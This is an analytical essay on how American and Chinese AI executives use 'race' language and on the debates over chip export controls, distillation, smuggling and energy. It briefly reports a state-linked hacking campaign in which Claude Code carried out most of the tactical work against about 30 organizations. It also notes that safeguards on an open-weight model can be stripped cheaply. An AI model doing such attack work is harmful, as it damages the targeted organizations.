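# How American and Chinese AI Executives Talk About a US–China AI Race

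## What American and Chinese executives mean by an AI race

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and people in both countries often call the competition between the two countries a race. American and Chinese executives use the word differently.

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang was then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI. A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan for winning, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

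In a conversation published in March 2026, a student asked Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, how the race between the United States and China would play out (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Tsai replied, "AI is a race among companies, but AI shouldn't be a race between countries."

Wang's line is race language, meaning wording that presents US–China competition in AI as a contest one country wins and the other loses. Tsai rejected such language, though not completely. A moment later, he acknowledged that some people expect military supremacy to go to whoever develops AI faster for military use, and asked only that everyone confine that rivalry to the military. Both men were addressing Americans, and Wang wanted something from his reader.

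### The speakers and their firms

Among the Americans, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips. He resigned in November 2026 and returned eleven days later. Lisa Su runs AMD, a smaller chip company that competes with Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, where Wang later became chief AI officer.

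Two officials come up often because executives echo or answer them. David Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI "czar" until he moved to the president's science council in early 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior AI policy adviser. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, June 2026) reported that he planned to leave by the end of that month.

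On the Chinese side, Tsai's Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and Lin Junyang was their technical lead as of January 2026. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Zhipu AI and is its chief scientist. Yang Zhilin founded and runs Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model alarmed Washington in July 2026. Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, leads AI research at Tencent. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek. These companies have released many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, while the leading American labs mostly sell access to their models without releasing the parameters.

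### Four events behind the argument

American fears of losing to China in AI go back to 2017. That year China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal for China to become a world leader in the field by 2030.

In October 2022 the Biden administration responded with export controls that limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The controls target compute, the computing power that a company needs to train a model and run it for customers, which comes mostly from specialized chips. Compute is easier to restrict than talent or ideas because chips are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones, but restricting it is still difficult. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H800, to sell in China under the rules. Chinese companies also rented time on restricted chips in foreign data centers, which the controls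 on sales did not cover. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department did not issue a rule on remote access until November 2026.

DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800 chips and released it on January 20, 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 performed competitively with American models while using a small fraction of the compute that people assumed those models needed. Within days, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, spoke of a "Sputnik moment," a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in the lead. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the two reactions and finds that people in Washington and Silicon Valley have responded to each major Chinese release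 since then by asking who is winning.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the Trump administration published in July under the heading "Winning the Race," opens its introduction by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." According to the next sentence, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. (The government's web page for the plan uses "security" instead of "military.") The introduction then compares this race to the space race. The comparison is odd because building the largest ecosystem has no recognizable end like the Moon landing.

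### Five notions of a race

That shift from one picture to another is common. After a day of speeches by officials and executives in September 2025, Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* called the race "an all-purpose card" that can support almost any position. The word is this flexible because it covers at least five ideas, each with its own standard for winning.

In a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the winner is whoever first builds an AI able to do most intellectual work a person can do. The argument for caring so much about being first has three steps, which Transformer traces through policy circles in the Biden years: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and its first owner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to bring lasting dominance over all rivals. If AGI instead arrives gradually, the runner-up may catch up before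 the leader can make much use of the lead. If it brings no decisive advantage, being first matters about as much as it does with any other important product. But if all three steps hold, even a two-month lead decides the race, and whatever either side sold beforehand matters little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a similar view in September 2026. In remarks quoted in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026), he said "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI.

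A race to AGI has no obvious finish line. R. David Edelman, a former Obama White House official, said on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that nobody will get "some big memo" when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already has. Chinese labs tend to define AGI as something "smart enough to do human work," according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a report from China's main AI conference. By that definition, AGI is a very useful product, and it is hard to see why the second country to get it would have lost for good.

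An arms race is a build-up in which two rivals each acquire weapons because the other is doing so. It has no finish line, and winning would mean gaining military superiority that the other side cannot match. Often, both sides spend more and neither becomes safer. Wang's statement to a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country quickest to integrate new technology "into war-fighting wins" fits this definition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum used the term more loosely when he said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Ryan Hass of Brookings played that clip as an example of how the administration explains its push for more energy production and less regulation, policies that are not themselves a weapons build-up.

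Sacks has described a race for world market share, in which winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." The American AI stack is the set of US chips, cloud services, models and software that companies sell together as a system for others to build on. The word "diffusion" can refer to the spread of this stack across world markets or to the spread of AI through a single economy. Because market shares add up to 100 percent, one country's gain in share is the other's loss, even if the market grows and both sell more. The result is never final, since a country that wins this year can lose customers the next.

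In an open-ended contest, the lead can keep changing and nobody ever finally wins. Tsai described AI competition this way to Sacks in September 2025, in All-In Podcast's *Joe Tsai on US-China Rivalry, AI’s Future, Owning the Nets/Liberty*. Sacks had said that the balance of power is to some degree zero-sum, even if economics is not, and that the United States must win the AI race. Tsai replied that there is "no such thing as winning the race," because one model leads for a week and another overtakes it the next. He also doubted that AI models have network effects, which make a marketplace more useful to each user as others join, so he saw no reason for the winner to take everything. Neither reason answers Sacks's point about power, since a state can gain a lasting military edge in a field where no company gains a lasting commercial one. But both are reasons not to treat the latest ranking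 of models as the final outcome.

Some Americans also hold the open-ended view. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Huang dismissed the idea of "a race with an endpoint" because, he said, both countries will be around and using AI for a long time. He has not been consistent, though. Eight months earlier, he had told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race," then issued a statement that it was vital for America to win "developers worldwide," according to Arab Times' *China is going to win the AI race* (2025). The statement was about a race for market share, but it is unclear what kind of race he meant in the prediction.

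Catching up with a leader is the last of the five, and the closest to how Chinese executives describe their own position. The measure is the capability gap, usually given as the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. The follower can close the gap without the leader failing or even slowing down, so talk of catching up need not be race language. It can become race language if the follower's aim shifts from parity to overtaking, as it already had in Xinhua's account of R1. The executives were more sober at AGI-Next, a meeting of Chinese AI leaders in Beijing in January 2026, where speakers warned that the gap remained wide and could grow, according to Caixin Global (2026).

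### Three statements that are hard to place

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China published in May 2026, objects to calling the competition a race because doing so "can give the false impression that there is a finish line." Huang could agree with that objection. Yet the paper also urges Washington to help "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, calls the race for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute," and ends by supporting those working to ensure that democracies are "winning in 2028."

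Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The United States has the better models in both, so winning means having a large enough lead by a certain date. The date comes from Anthropic's expectation that transformative AI will have arrived by then. The company also expects the lead to be self-reinforcing, since more compute allows more experiments, experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. This is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, except that winning is defined by the lead at a deadline rather than by reaching a finish line.

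The position can be coherent, since a few years of an endless contest can matter far more than the rest. Anthropic also has a reason to want a wide lead even if it doesn't last, because it thinks a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures. But whatever Anthropic says about the word "race," it uses race language in the paper when it calls for a commanding lead and talks about winning.

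"The metric is market share," Krishnan said in September 2025, in an interview reported in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, as one way to measure it. To his credit, he offers a metric, which most people who talk about the race do not. But he wants to count the whole stack, and the American share can differ from layer to layer. In an invented example, American models on American chips produce 60 of every 100 tokens in the world, Chinese models on American chips produce 25, and Chinese models on Chinese chips produce 15. The American share is then 85 percent by chips and 60 percent by models. Selling more chips to Chinese labs could raise the chip share and lower the model share, which is close to the objection Amodei made at the same event. It is also impossible to count all the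 tokens, because a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines need not report its use.

Market share also differs from Tsai's idea of winning. Pressed at Stanford, Tsai said that the winner will be the society where the most people use AI and benefit from it. He is counting the people who use AI, while Krishnan is counting whose models they use. Edelman says that American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models because these cost about 5 percent as much as American ones. By Krishnan's measure, each such company is a loss to the United States at the model layer, but by Tsai's it counts in America's favor because it is one more American business using AI. Anthropic includes both measures, listing domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts of the competition, and ranks both below the intelligence of the models.

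The last case is about a race among Chinese companies. In his AGI-Next talk, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Tang Jie used the idiom 你追我赶, "you chase me, I chase you," when describing the release of Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model in July 2025. He was talking about Zhipu, Qwen and Kimi, with one ahead on some days and another on others. "On that particular day, we were in front," he said. Out of context, the idiom sounds like a description of a neck-and-neck race with America. Tang's race is an open-ended contest among companies, the kind Tsai accepts, and it has no national winner.

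When Tang turned to the United States later in the same talk, he no longer described competitors chasing each other back and forth. He said the truth was probably that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening," although some people might think the Chinese models had overtaken the American ones. His reasons were that most American models are closed and that success with open models can lead Chinese developers to overrate their own work.

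## Competition with China as an argument for and against chip export controls

Anthropic and Nvidia both warn Washington about losing to China, but Anthropic argues that the United States should sell China fewer AI chips and Nvidia that it should sell more. Each company stands to gain from the policy it recommends, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

### Anthropic's case for controls

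In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a strategy he called an "entente." A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries, and use the resulting lead in AI to achieve military superiority. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it.

In January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar," and he thought China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China lacked them, the world would be "unipolar," at least for a while,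 because only the United States and its allies would have such models.

Anthropic has since taken the argument to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, testified that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison assumes that the chips matter mainly for military use, which is one of the points his opponents dispute.

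The fullest version is the May 2026 policy paper. Its argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will shift military power toward whoever has the best of it.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use such AI for repression at home and coercion abroad.
3. Compute is the bottleneck. China has the talent, energy and data to build frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, but not the chips.
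4. Well-enforced controls can keep Chinese models 12 to 24 months behind American ones in 2028, and a lead of that size is enough to matter.

Anthropic concludes that the US government should crack down on chip smuggling, stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, and tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. This conclusion depends on every premise of the argument, because the American lead is worth much less if better models do not bring military power, and does not exist if China can manage without the chips.

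### Whether better models mean a stronger military

Anthropic's best example is hacking. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The company thinks a government can deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years."

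That is plausible for hacking, but much less so for ships and missiles, which have to be built in factories. Chhabra told the senators that China's manufacturing and defense industrial base is more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. He used these figures to argue that China is better placed to exploit powerful AI once it has it. But they are also a reason to think that a country could have the better models and still lose a long war. Anthropic comes close to conceding this when it says that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

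A lead in AI would matter more if it helped the leader get further ahead, as Anthropic expects it to. Amodei put this cautiously in January 2025, writing of "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become a durable one. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* raises a simpler problem, which is that China could steal the first models capable of producing such a lead almost as soon as they existed. One answer there is that China would probably lack the compute to run enough copies of them. If that is right, the risk of theft is a reason to keep the controls, since they would limit China's ability to run stolen models as well as train new ones.

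### What the Communist Party would do with powerful AI

Anthropic cites Xinjiang as evidence of misuse. Chinese security agencies in the western region use facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people. Anthropic also worries that AI may replace the people authoritarian rulers have always needed to carry out their orders.

Chinese agencies built the Xinjiang mass surveillance system without today's frontier models, so keeping Chinese labs a year or two behind the frontier will not undo it. At most, it will delay what Anthropic fears more, a state that does not need human enforcers.

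Chhabra's second example to the senators was a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. The hackers had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, and the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic linked the hackers to the Chinese state with high confidence. Chip controls could not have prevented this, because the hackers were using an American model. Anthropic could reply that it caught them and disrupted the campaign only because they were using its model, and that it could not have done so if they had used a Chinese one.

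Some critics object to the choice Amodei offers. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* describes it as a choice between living under all-powerful AI owned by Americans or by the Chinese. Amodei wrote that he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it AI's benefits in science and medicine. But he was comfortable with a "commanding and long-lasting lead" for the United States and its allies. Someone who would not trust any country with such a lead would need evidence that the United States and its allies would not misuse it, as well as evidence that the Chinese government would.

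### Whether Chinese labs can manage with fewer chips

People who dispute that compute is the bottleneck usually cite R1, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's weakened chips. Perhaps scarcity forced DeepSeek's engineers to become efficient, and China learned to do without the best chips because of the controls.

Amodei answered that V3, the DeepSeek model underneath R1, was at best on the existing trend in training costs. Better methods constantly reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality, and he guessed that this cost was falling by a factor of about four every year. On that trend, a model as good as the leading American ones should have been three or four times cheaper to train by the time DeepSeek trained V3. V3 was also worse than those models, which he estimated was equivalent to another factor of two. Together, the two factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train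 without any breakthrough.

He also argued that DeepSeek was not very short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He wrote that the controls were never designed to stop purchases of that size. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. When training becomes cheaper, companies use the savings to train better models instead of buying fewer chips.

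This is a good answer to the claim that R1 made chips unimportant. It does not show how big a lead the controls can produce, but Anthropic's numbers allow a rough estimate. The May 2026 paper cites a study in which tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A lab with one eleventh of the leader's compute would have to wait until methods became 11 times more efficient before it could train the leader's current model. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, the wait is log 11 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years. This is about 21 months, within Anthropic's target range of 12 to 24. The estimate is crude because it treats each country as a single lab and relies on Amodei's guess about efficiency, but the target is at least consistent with Anthropic's other beliefs.

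In May 2026, Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. At Amodei's rate, a lab six months behind would have half the leader's compute. China produces far less than half as much compute as the United States and its allies, so its labs must be getting chips from elsewhere or compensating for having fewer. Anthropic says they are doing both, by smuggling and renting restricted chips and by copying American models.

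### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have a strong reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and help it improve. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls. It also cites a projection, based on Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans, that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

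Huawei's output can fall as a share of Nvidia's without falling in absolute terms, though. If Nvidia's production doubles between 2026 and 2027, a drop from 4 percent to 2 percent leaves Huawei's output unchanged. If Nvidia's production triples, Huawei's grows by half. The figures also leave out other Chinese chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips had already cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. That is compatible with a small share of Nvidia's output, because a chipmaker can dominate a market that is short of chips while producing very little by Nvidia's standards.

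Amodei gave a better reply in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He granted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. With a two-year lead, he said, the United States could spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead.

On this view, export controls are worthwhile even if they strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s, because they hold back Chinese AI in the 2020s. That makes sense if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects. If it arrives in 2040, the United States will have given up its advantage in chips too early. Much of the dispute over Huawei is therefore about how soon powerful AI will come.

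### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. The technique is legitimate and common, but Anthropic complains that Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect its models' answers in bulk, and train their own models on them in violation of its terms of service.

Anthropic's position on distillation has hardened. In January 2025, Amodei declined to take a view on reports that DeepSeek had distilled American models. By December, Chhabra was telling senators that Chinese labs used distillation to "freeload" on American ones. The May 2026 paper calls the practice "systematic industrial espionage." It also suggests that Congress clarify that such distillation is illegal, so current law is apparently less clear than "espionage" implies.

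The US government endorsed the accusation in September 2026 in *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agencies found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, partly through gray-market resellers that helped them get around American companies' restrictions on users in China. Moonshot, for example, took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew, and they called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

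The advisory's claim about DeepSeek conflicts with the release dates of some of the models it names. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. The error makes the advisory poor evidence of how DeepSeek built R1, the model that started the argument, but it does not discredit the findings about other companies.

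DeepSeek gave its own account in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by those models, so V3 could have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. The agencies, by contrast, describe an organized campaign to collect outputs for training R1 and V3.

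If the agencies are right, the case for chip controls is stronger in one way and weaker in another. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it took, so the company was less efficient than it appeared, and R1 is weaker evidence that Chinese labs can overcome a chip shortage through innovation. But a lab that can copy a frontier model needs less compute to stay close to it, and chip controls do little to prevent copying. Anthropic replies that distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute. Even so, it does not expect chip controls alone to produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, and in its paper it also asks Washington to act against distillation.

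### Nvidia's case for selling chips

Huang and Sacks also say that America must win, but they mean a win in market share. Their argument, in the same form, runs as follows:

1. America wins if most of the world's AI runs on the American AI stack.
2. Developers tend to stay with the chips and software they know, so selling to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on American suppliers.
3. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Huawei will take the whole market and use the revenue to compete with Nvidia everywhere else.
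4. Chips that are somewhat behind Nvidia's best can hold the Chinese market without giving Chinese labs the lead.

Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sacks made the point about Huawei in the summer of 2025 while defending sales of a weaker Nvidia chip. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

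In November 2025, Huang predicted that China would win the AI race. That prediction fits the argument against export controls only if the race is for market share, where a company that fears losing customers should sell to them. If the race is to AGI, the same prediction is a reason to keep chips from China. Huang's later statement about winning developers worldwide framed the race as one for market share again, in which Nvidia's sales help America.

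The claim about Huawei depends on whether Nvidia's chips would replace Huawei's or add to them. Chinese companies want more compute than Huawei can make, so Huawei can sell all its chips even if Nvidia sells in China too, and an Nvidia chip mostly adds to China's total. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, China meets its needs at home partly with American chips, which leaves it free to export its own older chips to poorer countries. Sales to China would then reduce America's share of the world market, which Huang and Sacks want to increase.

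### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia could sell the H20 in China after Washington banned the H800 in October 2023. The H20 is poor for training models but good for running them. Amodei wanted it banned because running a model had become part of how labs build reasoning models like R1. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales by requiring a license. In July it reversed this after Huang lobbied the president, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

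The H200 is much more powerful. On December 2, 2025, Chhabra urged the Senate to keep chips of that class from China, and said relaxing the controls would come to look as foolish as letting China into the World Trade Organization. Six days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. In January 2026 the government began reviewing H200 license applications one by one, with a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States to China. It approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

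After that, Beijing was the obstacle. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import licenses. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped. Colette Kress, who was running the company during Huang's absence, did not explain why.

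Amodei had told ChinaTalk that controls could keep Chinese companies from getting something like a million chips. James put the US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 H200s per company. If all ten buyers had the full allowance, they could legally have bought a million chips in total, but in 2026 Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of mainland China.

This is evidence against the theory that selling chips to China would make it dependent on them. American officials had said openly that they wanted China hooked on American chips, but the Chinese government resisted, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. Chhabra had predicted this to the Senate, saying that the only "addiction" Beijing would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. Sacks said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

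China was already pursuing self-reliance in chips before the controls. Huang's defenders can reply that the controls taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, and they are probably partly right. But selling more chips now will not convince Beijing that a future president would never cut off the supply.

Washington moved the other way in November 2026, when BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes export rules, announced controls on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). Data centers abroad that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies now need a license for the chips they use, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most buyers of such chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need one, unless they belong to American companies. In the same announcement, BIS said it was committed to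 promoting American technology around the world, which is Sacks's goal.

The administration approved H200 sales in January and restricted rentals in November. That order is odd if the goal is to keep China dependent, because renting serves that goal better than selling. Amodei pointed out in 2025 that the United States can immediately cut off a company that rents chips, while a company that owns them can "make model after model."

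The new rule will also test Anthropic's argument. If rented chips have been keeping Chinese labs close to the frontier, the capability gap should widen once the labs lose access. If the government enforces the rule well and the gap stays at a few months through 2027, compute will look like much less of a bottleneck than Anthropic believes.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, he and the chairman, Tim Scott, both used the language of a race to defend opposite views of Nvidia's business in China. Scott opened by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He added that the race was "not simply about market share," the measure Sacks and Krishnan use to define it. Huang told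 the senators that America must win the global AI race (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

Huang also conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company at the center of the affair. The Justice Department is also investigating.

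Megaspeed's history shows how hard it is to control where chips go. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts it, drawing on New York Times reporting. In October 2023, Washington barred sales of AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed to a newly created Singaporean owner, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The sellers needed no license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

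McGuire, who favors strict controls, thinks the hearing failed at its main task of establishing how many chips had reached China. Without that number, it is hard to judge either side's case. Amodei's argument in 2025 depended on smuggling staying small, and he thought even $10 billion would be hard to hide. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. If Megaspeed also diverted chips, the total could be a large fraction of $10 billion.

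But smuggling weakens Nvidia's argument too. Huang and Sacks want Washington to sell China weaker chips and keep the best ones at home. If China can get the best chips illegally, the weaker ones add to its supply instead of replacing them. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

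### Chinese models inside American companies

Two weeks before the hearing, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American business. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), and in the headline they accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. Lutnick has said he hopes American chips will have the same effect in China.

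The chairmen examined the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the adoption to low cost, easy customization and performance near the frontier, and finds that no American open-weight model competes at that price. The chairmen call such use widespread but admit that much of it is hard to track. In May, Anthropic had said that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier ones. Both may be right, since many businesses could be using Chinese models while far more use the leading closed ones.

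The findings are awkward for Sacks because Chinese labs are now winning American customers for their models. Selling chips to those labs does not bring the customers back, and it may help the labs build the next model that American companies switch to. Nvidia loses much less when American companies switch, because they can run the Chinese models they download on Nvidia's chips.

The chairmen compare the danger of the models to that of equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think AI models could be worse, because developers can adapt and rename a model until nobody can tell where it came from.

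The comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. But the company still depends on China for the next version. According to the chairmen, new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

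Their case is stronger on hacking. In September 2026, an unnamed American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The chairmen concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Anthropic's argument depends most on a lead in hacking, where a better model can be used as a weapon without manufacturing anything, but four years of chip controls have not secured even a six-month lead there.

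## Competition with China as an argument for power plants, data centers and public money

American AI executives also bring up China when they ask Washington to help them build data centers and power plants. They argue that AI needs computing power, which needs electricity, and that China is adding generating capacity many times faster than the United States. Unless Washington speeds up permits and supports construction, they say, America will lose the race. The United States really is slow to build power plants and power lines, but China's faster growth in generating capacity has much less to do with AI.

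### What the executives asked for

Alexandr Wang's letter on winning the "AI war," which Scale AI published, dealt with energy only briefly. He asked for an "aggressive energy plan" within 100 days to give America the cheapest electricity in the world, but did not estimate how much power AI would need or compare American and Chinese power plants. He compared government spending instead, writing that China outspent Washington about ten to one on putting AI to use, and that Washington spent too much on algorithms and too little on compute and on data, which Scale AI sells. Wang told Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, that he was writing partly because the new White House was seeking the industry's advice.

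Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already projected in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2030 a single cluster of computers for training AI could draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. He thought American natural gas could supply the cluster if the government and the technology companies relaxed their rules and climate commitments.

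Four executives made this argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, at a hearing published as *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race." Sam Altman told the senators that the cost of AI would eventually "converge to the cost of energy," and that he could think of no more important long-term investment for the country than energy. Michael Intrator, who runs the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, called the difficulty of getting permits and power for large projects America's "Achilles heel." In his written testimony, he warned that China's faster approvals could "compress years into months."

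Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, gave more specific testimony, which complicates the argument. He said that his industry would account for only 15 percent of the additional electricity the country needs. In his experience, the slowest permit was a federal one for building on wetlands, which often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. He thought the biggest obstacle to building data centers might be a shortage of electricians and pipefitters. When Cruz asked who was winning the race, Smith replied that the outcome would depend mostly on whose technology the rest of the world adopted, which would mean that a Microsoft data center in Poland could help the United States as much as one in Wisconsin.

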